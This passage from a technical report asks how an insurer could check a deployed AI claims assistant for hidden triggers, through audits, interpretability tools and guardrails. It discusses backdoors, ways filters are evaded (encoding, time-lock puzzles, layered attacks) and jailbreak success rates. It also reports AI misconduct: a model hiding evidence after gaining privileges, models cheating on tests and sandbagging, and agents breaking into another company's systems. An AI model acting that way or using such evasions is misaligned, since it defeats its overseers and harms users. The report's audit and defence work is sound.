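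This result also applies only to querying. A person with the weights might find the part of the model that checks the signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result in which the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect everything. The attacker in that case controls only the random numbers used in training. However, the second result covers only a few specific learning methods, all much simpler than a language model.

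### Who could plant such a trigger

An attacker may only be able to add examples to the training data, which gives them much less control than a dishonest trainer has. The model then has to learn the trigger from those examples, and Kaneko proves that this makes a cryptographic trigger impossible. Suppose a set of labelled examples teaches the model to tell inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get a program that also recognises the trigger. So if a trigger is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, an attacker can't teach it to the model through the labels alone.

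In Kaneko's experiments, the attack's success rose and fell with the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attack began to work at about the point where the defender could reconstruct the trigger. The attack and the reconstruction both stayed at chance when the trigger depended on a key that made its rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

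This limits who could plant a signature-based backdoor. The attacker has to influence training through something other than the labels, for example by writing to the weights directly or controlling the random numbers. The insurer would suspect the provider or someone who had broken into its systems, and probably not a stranger who had posted poisoned text on the web.

The proof does not help the insurer find a trigger, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples. Kaneko notes that even access to the weights does not by itself supply them. A stranger's poisoned text might be enough to teach a model to treat the reference number 58203917 as a trigger. A few examples would make that trigger obvious, but a tester without any would have 100 million eight-digit numbers to try.

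### Failures that leave clues

Srivastava's unsafe models are built to be as hard to detect as possible, and the paper says that its bounds do not imply that ordinary trained models behave like this. The proofs require the model to be perfectly normal on every input without the trigger. If it isn't, a search for the trigger can be far faster. Suppose each correct digit of the reference number made an undeserved refund slightly more likely. A tester could then find the digits one at a time, comparing at most 80 options instead of 100 million. Each comparison would need repeated samples, but the search would still be practical.

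Natural failures often leave clues that a search can follow. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests, the chance of a harmful output varied by several orders of magnitude rather than switching between 0 and 100%. If an assistant complies when told "your colleague already approved this", it will probably also comply occasionally when told "someone on your team said it was fine", and a search program can work from one to the other. It is less clear whether this holds for models that recognise tests. A model might respond to many small signs of artificiality, in which case removing some of them would change its behaviour slightly and give the tester something to follow. But it might also respond to signs that no tester has thought to vary.

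### What the white-box result adds

Srivastava also offers a positive result for testers who can see inside the model. They use a *probe*, a program that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger is active. Let $\gamma$ be the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, so that a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one 0. To estimate the real failure rate to within $r$, with a chance of at most $\eta$ of a larger error, Srivastava says it is enough to collect

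$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and as many again from the test distribution. The trigger's frequency in the test, $\varepsilon$, has disappeared from the formula, and Srivastava presents this as a way past the limits on outside querying.

But the white-box tester has samples from deployment as well as access to the internals, and the black-box tester had neither. If a trigger appears in 1% of real conversations, a tester who draws queries from those conversations has a 95% chance of encountering it within 300 queries, even without a probe.

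The same is true of estimating the failure rate. If a probe is right 90% of the time both with and without the trigger, then $\gamma = 0.8$. If the insurer wants an estimate within one percentage point with 95% confidence, Srivastava's formula then requires about 1.5 million conversations from deployment. The insurer could instead draw real conversations at random, ignore the internals, and have a judge count the failures. Applying the inequality Srivastava uses directly to that count requires about 18,400 conversations. Srivastava's method also requires judging the harm in each conversation, so the probe saves no work.

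The proof also contains an error in the step that corrects for the probe's mistakes. Suppose the trigger is present in 10% of real conversations, always causes a failure, and is the only cause of failure, so the true failure rate is 10%. With the 90% probe and every sample taken from deployment, the method's estimate converges to 1.2% as the tester collects more data. Someone could probably design a correct estimator, and a good probe may be useful for other purposes, such as finding the trigger. But this theorem does not show that access to the internals overcomes the limits on querying.

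The insurer keeps logs of live conversations, so it can judge a random sample of them every month. This also avoids using tests that look artificial. But it can only find triggers that have already appeared in real use. If an attacker doesn't use the reference number until the day of the theft, the logs will contain no trace of it before then, and the insurer would have to rely on the refund tool's $50 limit to reduce the damage.

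## What access to the model's internals adds

A tester who can only send queries has to guess the reference number 58203917 to expose the undeserved refund. Someone with the weights could instead look for signs of the hidden behaviour in the model's activations. The tools for doing this are called *interpretability* tools. Most of them read the activations, and one alters them:

| Tool | How it works |
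|---|---|
| Probe | A small program learns from labelled examples to answer one question about the activations, such as whether a reply is a lie. |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries, called *features*, from a large dictionary, and people or models then label the entries. |
| Logit lens | Software applies the model's last step to activations from partway through, which shows the tokens the model favours at that stage. |
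| Gradient attribution | Software calculates how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. |
| Steering | A tester adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations while the model writes, and sees how the output changes. |
| Activation oracle | A specially trained copy of the model answers questions in English about activations. |
| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. |

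Researchers have used these tools to find things that outputs alone did not show. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic's audits of its own models. In one, researchers training Claude Opus 4.8 used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. In the other, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic also credits NLAs with helping to find the training data that made an early Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

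Activations can also contain information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to work out an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay.

### Why no tool gives a complete list of behaviours

The researcher chooses the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which limits its use as the inventory the insurer wants, one that someone could check entry by entry. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes that size from the number of features in the model, which nobody knows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed that these dictionaries are incomplete and found that entries in a large dictionary often break down into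 combinations of entries from a smaller one. The number of features found therefore depends on the dictionary, much as the number of failure modes depends on how broadly testers group them.

Even a complete inventory of features would not be a list of behaviours. A feature labelled "insurance claim approved", for example, might be active both when the assistant wrongly announces an approval and when it correctly explains that only an adjuster can approve a claim. The insurer needs to know when the assistant will produce the forbidden output, but the label only describes the subject that both cases share.

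Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether interpretability tools help predict which prompt edits will change a model's behaviour. They looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated what a piece of code would return in 26 of 30 responses when the code named two values "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when it named them "a" and "b". They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Claude's predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone.

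The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 tried to improve each tool's prompts and settings in an overnight run.

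NLA descriptions are easier to read than lists of features, but they can be false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that NLAs make false claims about the text the model was reading, and that the rate of false claims does not fall with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but adds more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by having a judge reward true ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

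Describing every token of a long transcript with an NLA takes too much compute. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text takes less, and in Bazzani and Mossing's tests it made invented facts easier to detect when they ran through a whole passage. But averaging made a secret word harder to recover, because the descriptions mentioned the word mostly at one point in the conversation. A trigger that affects only a few tokens could disappear in the average in the same way.

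### AuditBench

To measure how much a tool helps, researchers need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to see, while others, such as giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback, appear only in certain contexts.

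Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. They planted the behaviour by training on either example conversations or 40,000 documents that describe it. To teach concealment, they trained the models on replies that did not reveal the behaviour. For half the models they also penalised confessions, which made those models harder to audit.

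The investigator is itself a model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target, write system prompts, and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 set-ups, with 16 investigations of every model in each. They published the benchmark in February 2026 and later found an error in the training data that had taught some models to write the user's next message as well as their own. They retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. These are some of the new results:

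| Investigator's tools | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw text completions | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool works without access to the model's internals. A second model writes 20 or 100 pieces of text, and the target continues each one outside the usual chat format, which can expose what it learned in training. Investigators using this tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but the gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations. When investigators had to write the texts themselves, they never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs, and their success rate was no better than with plain chat.

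White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training. They lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

The tools helped the investigator in some cases and misled it in others. One group of models had a planted scepticism towards AI regulation. On one version, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. Another model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of such problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about coding and missed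 the behaviour. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

The 35.5% may be the relevant figure for the insurer, because the best black-box tools need to send text without chat formatting, have the model write the user's messages, or supply the opening words of its reply. An ordinary chat API may allow none of these.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a stronger investigator might do better, but there seems to be no published rerun with one. A later improvement came from a better tool. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained one small add-on, the adapter, that makes any of the copies describe its own behaviour when asked. AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter,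 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The paper's baselines differ from those in the revised AuditBench, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 58.0% above.

The adapter works less well on behaviours that were already present in the model it was trained on. In a test of two behaviours, 22% to 26% of responses described the behaviour when researchers had added it after training the adapter, but only 8% to 10% did when it was present before that training.

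### What planted behaviours can and cannot measure

AuditBench's success rates measure *recall*, the share of hidden behaviours that an investigation finds. Ordinary red teaming can't show this share. The success rates don't count false alarms, because the investigator knows there is something to find and can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

False alarms can be common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read transcripts and either described the model's hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. For a Llama 70B model with no planted quirk, the auditor was correct only about half the time.

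A test that includes harmless models can measure false alarms as well as missed detections. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide, and there were only three of them. A method that catches only 40% of such models would still catch all three about 6% of the time.

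Recall may also differ for behaviours that nobody planted. Planted ones may be easier to find, since Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault may also write another such document when given raw text to continue. But planted behaviours may be harder to find in AuditBench, because its models learned to conceal them, while nobody has trained the insurer's assistant to hide its habit of announcing approvals.

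The way researchers train these models can affect which tools seem to work. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. Some models explained their rule correctly, some falsely, and some not at all. An agent had to predict a model's other decisions from ten examples. When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit.

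Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the training had damaged some of these models' general abilities. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its poor result in *Pando* may be partly due to that damage.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

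If a provider refuses to share internals, an auditor might make up for it with more queries or a larger analysis program. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures this trade-off in three tasks. Each task uses a probe as the auditor and varies how many of the audited model's layers the probe can read, how many queries the probe gets, and how large the probe is.

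The first task was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. The second was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to use the probe to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The table gives the improvements, which for the last two tasks are in AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen bad response above a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

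| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups | error falls by 0.01–0.03 | error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Swapped responses | AUROC rises by about 0.19 | helps up to about 100 queries per model | rarely helps |
| Lies | 0.13 from one hidden layer, at most 0.01 from each further layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | at most 0.035 |

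The difference between groups depends only on the model's outputs, so it makes sense that collecting more outputs helps most to measure it. The same is probably true of the insurer's average failure rate.

For detecting lies, queries could nearly replace access to the model's internals. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without any of the model's hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, while one trained on 100 transcripts with a single hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. These scores apply only to the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which the system prompt told the model to deceive. With the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others. Training on more transcripts often made the probe slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie, perhaps because it learned details specific to the first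 kind.

These results are compatible with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues that covers a wider range of access. It argues that weights let an auditor mount stronger attacks and train the model further, and that auditors also need training data and documentation. Goyal and colleagues tested only probes that read activations and outputs. Their second task supports the case for access, because a probe given only the model's final predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it used. Weights also make importance sampling possible, and the guarantee that a signature-based trigger stays hidden from queries doesn't apply to someone who can inspect the weights.

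Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 contest in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. The team that failed had only API access, according to Goyal and colleagues. Access to training data may explain some of the difference, so the contest doesn't show how much the internals contributed.

In another contest, the hidden behaviour was deliberately doing badly on tests. According to Shenoy and colleagues, neither prompting nor probes reliably identified the models that did this. Their own adapter later gave a partial signal. With it, these models described such behaviour in 33% of responses, compared with about 16% for similar models that didn't have the behaviour.

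### What a deployer can do with each kind of access

A deployer with ordinary API access can't use any of the tools in the first table, but it can often find the cause of a known failure by editing prompts. Each investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2, used 5 to 15 edits, and needed only the model's outputs. The insurer could remove "your colleague already approved this" from a failed conversation, run each version 30 times, and compare the failure rates.

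This doesn't help with behaviour that has not appeared yet. The insurer depends largely on the provider's own audits to find such behaviour. It should ask what share of planted behaviours those audits find, and how often they flag a harmless model.

A deployer that runs open weights can use every tool, but AuditBench suggests starting with raw text completion and the other black-box methods. The deployer could then try activation oracles, which did relatively well among the white-box tools, or the NLAs that Anthropic has released for several open models. A probe trained on known false approvals could help sort logged conversations, though it might miss other kinds of false statements. Any tool's output still has to be checked against the model's behavior. For example, if an NLA description mentions a secret plan to issue refunds, the deployer still has to find a conversation in which the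 model issues one.

A deployer that relies on an outside auditor needs to know what the auditor was allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and describe the first as the peak of current practice. The second requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

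Outsiders may get little access even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

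A clean report, like a failed red-teaming campaign, is stronger evidence that a model is harmless if the auditor rarely flags harmless models. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that its model has a hidden harmful behaviour. If the auditor finds 58% of such behaviours and never flags a harmless model, a clean report lowers that chance to about 4.5%. If the auditor has the same detection rate but flags half of harmless models, a clean report lowers it only to about 8.5%.

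## What guardrails can and cannot guarantee

Guardrails can stop some of a model's failures from doing harm, but they can't remove those failures from the model. Guardrails can act on the model's inputs, on its outputs, or on each tool call before it runs.

An input filter checks the customer's message and any uploaded document. It can stop an attack before the model responds, but it has to predict what the model would have done. It also can't prevent errors that follow harmless input, such as when an honest customer asks an ordinary question and the assistant wrongly announces an approval. An output filter has more information because it checks the reply, but the customer has to wait for the check to finish. A tool-call check examines a short formatted request, such as a $50 refund on a particular contract, which is much easier to judge than a paragraph of prose.

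In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend that filters check the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages. They also suggest monitoring the model's reasoning and activations. If the model is closed, only its provider can do this.

A check's position in the system can matter more than its sophistication. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan tested whether defences could enforce a deliberately trivial ban on the word "purple". Defences that retrained the model or altered its input failed to keep the word out of its replies. A line of code that searched each reply for "purple" would have caught it every time.

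### When a perfect output filter exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out which policies a filter can enforce perfectly. They call a filter *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in finite time, whether the policy forbids it. They prove that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

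The proof is short:

1. If an algorithm decides the policy, that algorithm is an exact filter.
2. Now suppose that an exact filter exists. It judges a reply together with the prompt that led to it, so to use it on some text, we need a prompt that can produce that text. We run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until the text comes out. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text.
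3. We give the filter that prompt and the text. Its verdict must be correct, so the search and the filter together make an algorithm that decides the policy.

If the policy is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it decide the policy. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

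A rule against programs that do harm is undecidable. If we take any harmless program and add a final step that deletes the insurer's customer database, the new program does harm exactly when the original one finishes. We could therefore use a perfect filter to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do.

It isn't clear that the insurer's own rule is undecidable. A ban on the word "approved" is easily decidable. For a rule against messages that lead the reader to do something harmful, Amer and colleagues prove undecidability only for an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say their result is not a theorem about persuasion. The insurer's more immediate problem is that nobody has specified which sentences count as announcing an approval.

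### What the theorem leaves open

Every deployed model has a maximum output length, and therefore finitely many possible outputs, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. A complete list of the forbidden outputs would be an exact filter. Such a list is impractical, since there are $10^{500}$ possible replies of just 100 tokens, but the theorem still doesn't prove that a particular product can't have a perfect filter.

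The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a filter errs in practice, because the filter's infinitely many errors could all be on texts that never occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs, and any small positive number $\delta$, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and blocks a permitted one with probability less than $\delta$. It uses a finite list of texts covering all but a share $\delta$ of the outputs, passes the permitted texts on that list, and blocks everything else.

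The insurer could build a small version of this by having its staff write and review, say, 400 replies and letting the model choose only among them. If those replies cover 90% of conversations, the other 10% go to a person. This guarantees that no customer reads an unreviewed sentence from the assistant. But the service becomes less useful, and a reviewed sentence can still be false in context, such as "your claim is under review" when an adjuster has already refused it.

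A low average error rate says little about deliberate attacks. Suppose an attacker is behind a share $\alpha$ of conversations, gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and causes a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time. The expected loss per conversation is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

however accurate the filter is on average. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, 30% of attacks succeed and each costs $50 (invented figures), the insurer loses at least $1,500 a month.

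### Disguised text and hidden instructions

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already used a similar argument about programs to show that filtering harmful code is an undecidable problem. They also proved that a filter for outputs of limited length has to block everything or nothing if the policy forbids whatever the reader can decode. A user can tell the model to reply in a reversible encoding that turns some forbidden text into an innocent one, then decode the reply. A filter that doesn't know the encoding has to block the innocent text to enforce the policy. Because a suitable encoding exists for any innocent text, the same applies to every output.

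This is consistent with the perfect filter for limited lengths, because Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of texts, whereas here it depends on what the reader knows. Which definition applies depends on the harm. If a customer gets the assistant to write "your claim is approved" in encoded form, they have probably misled only themselves, so the insurer can judge the text as it stands. But if the assistant encodes a stranger's contract details, the stranger's privacy is breached even though the output filter found nothing.

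The proof assumes that the model can apply the code correctly and that the filter can check only the reply. An input filter might detect the request for coded text. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their result for limited lengths does not cover input filters, although they argue that judging inputs that contain programs raises the undecidable problem again.

They also point out that someone can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. Even a perfect filter would pass every piece, because no single output breaks the policy. They conclude that filtering should be treated as a security problem, which calls for access controls and user monitoring as well as better classifiers.

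A filter may also be possible in principle but too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show how this can happen with a *time-lock puzzle*, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computing to open. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle. The result looks like random numbers.
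2. A text generator that writes harmless prompts normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker feeds it the puzzle instead, and out comes what looks like an ordinary prompt.
3. The target model works back from the words to the numbers, opens the puzzle and follows the instruction.
4. An input filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to open the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

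Deployers usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model, so the assumption about speed is realistic. The target model is less realistic. Ball and colleagues build a model that looks for puzzles and obeys them, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. Their theorem shows that some models cannot be protected with a fast input filter, but not that the insurer's model is one of them.

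The same paper has a similar result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The result concerns outputs whose harm is hard to recognise. When it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful, the paper notes, an output filter is trivial to build. A refund above $50 is easy to recognise, so the insurer's software can reject it without knowing anything about the prompt that led to it.

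### Hard limits on actions

Amer and colleagues prove that a *monitor*, which checks each action before it happens, can be exact even where a filter cannot. A monitor can stop a program when it is about to send the command to delete a database, even though no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and predict whether it will ever do so. The monitor needs a definite list of forbidden actions, and it must observe every action and be able to block it.

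A limit of this kind bounds the insurer's losses whatever the model produces. With only the $50 limit, and one refund per conversation, the worst possible month would cost $50 million. Suppose the refund tool also allows one refund per contract per month and $10,000 a day in total (invented limits). The most the insurer can lose in 30 days is then

$$30 \times \$10{,}000 = \$300{,}000$$

and someone who controls 20 contracts can take at most $1,000 a month. The bound still holds if the attacker knows a secret trigger or the provider replaces the model overnight. There is a price, however. An attacker who uses up the daily total early in the morning leaves honest customers waiting for staff to pay them.

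The insurer can get a stronger guarantee where a tool can check the facts itself. If eligibility for a refund depends only on records in the insurer's database, the refund tool can check them and reject every ineligible request. The lookup tool can take the customer's identity from the login and ignore any contract number the model supplies, so it never opens another customer's contract. But when a refund depends on what an uploaded invoice means, the tool has to rely on someone's interpretation, so the dollar limits still matter.

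These guarantees hold only if the software works correctly and no action bypasses it. If two refund requests arrive together and the tool checks the running total before recording either, it may approve both even if together they exceed the limit. Staff may also issue larger refunds by hand because the assistant's summary recommends them, and the tool's limit doesn't cover those payments.

False approvals are harder to control, because the harmful action is sending a particular sentence. A monitor can hold the message back, but it has to judge the text first, which is the same problem the output filter has. The insurer might reduce the harm from a false approval, for example by requiring an adjuster's reference number on every approval and telling customers that an approval without one is invalid.

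### A certified input filter

A different kind of guarantee covers attackers who add text to a message to get it past an input filter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method called erase-and-check. Suppose the insurer's filter correctly flags a message that demands an undeserved refund, but passes the same message when an attacker adds a certain string of nonsense to the end. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full message, then with the last token removed, then with the last two removed, and so on up to a chosen number $d$. It blocks the message if the filter flags any version.

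If the added string has at most $d$ tokens, one of those versions is the original message, which the filter flags, so no string of that length can get the message through, however the attacker chooses it. The proof assumes only that the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text.

The filter has to run $d+1$ times for each message, or 21 times for endings of up to 20 tokens. False alarms also rise, because a harmless message is flagged if the filter wrongly flags any version of it. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of texts, the combined rate could reach 10.5%, although it will probably be lower because the versions are so similar.

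The number of filter runs grows quickly if the attacker can put the extra text elsewhere. If the message is 100 tokens long, including the added text, the filter needs 1,811 runs to cover one unbroken string placed anywhere. If the attacker scatters 20 tokens through the message, there are more than $10^{20}$ versions to check. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the message instead of adding to it, or a message that the filter would have missed even without the added text.

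### False alarms when harm is rare

Most guardrails have no proof behind them, only measured error rates. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 1,000,000 monthly conversations are harmful, and an output filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest (invented figures):

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful conversations | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless conversations | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

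Fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations are harmful. In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations is harmful, and the filter flags a share $s$ of harmful conversations and a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For half of the flags to be correct, the insurer would have to cut its false alarm rate from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

The effect of false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged reply. If the software blocks it, about one honest customer in 200 gets an error message. If a person reviews it first, at two minutes per reply, this takes about 170 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Such review may be worthwhile for conversations that could expose a contract, but probably not for lapses in tone.

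The 95% detection rate may also be lower on new attacks. F5's *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails* describes a study in which the accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, a model built to detect harmful text, fell from about 91% on public benchmarks to 33.8% on new attack prompts. Researchers at F5, a security company, observed something similar in models tested on new variations of known attacks. If the insurer's detection rate fell that far, it would catch about 34 harmful conversations a month and still have around 5,000 false alarms.

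### Layers of filters

Adding another filter seems an obvious remedy. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful conversations and their errors are independent, both miss only $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%. If they have the same blind spots, both miss the same 5% and the extra filter adds nothing. For cases in between, let $m$ be the miss rate of each filter and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share that gets past both is

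$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.5 this is 2.6%, about ten times the figure for independent errors. The insurer shouldn't assume independence just because it bought the filters from different companies. Kohli's panel of judges showed how similar the errors of different companies' models can be.

If either filter can block a reply, false alarms also add up, to as many as 10,000 a month. Blocking only the replies that both filters flag would reduce false alarms but let through up to 10% of harmful conversations. A tool-call check is a more useful second layer than another text filter because it relies on different information, so it can't be fooled by clever wording in text it doesn't process.

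An attacker can also target the layers one at a time, so a low miss rate on ordinary traffic does not guarantee that the filters will stop an attack. FAR.AI's *model evaluation* page summarises a 2025 project, STACK, that attacked layered filters in this way. STACK succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios, while conventional attacks on the same defences never succeeded.

### How current safeguards hold up

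FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tested the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks and combined them into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 that an experienced red teamer designed. They used these to request help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. A jailbreak counted as *universal* if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five areas.

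| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyber attacks alone. All these costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating real prices. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

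Finding no universal attacks is encouraging, but it doesn't show that none exist. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 random attacks is consistent with up to 0.3% of such attacks being universal, and the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. The automated judges also missed about 24% of the successes that people identified in a sample of responses. Most importantly, Timm and colleagues tested only attacks fixed in advance, not the often more powerful methods that adapt to the model's replies.

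People who can adapt their attacks have done better. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every system the institute tested had eventually failed, although the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got a feasible plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). These requests differed from FAR.AI's, so the results don't contradict the table, but they show that resisting fixed attacks reveals little about whether a system can resist a patient person.

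Even a few more messages can make an attack much more likely to succeed. In Cisco tests reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), the attack success rate rose from 2.7% with one message to 24.7% with several against GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% against Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking of the models also changed, so the insurer shouldn't choose a model for long conversations based on single-message scores.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for newer models. Gray Swan, a security company, measures the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds in getting help with a weapon:

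| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

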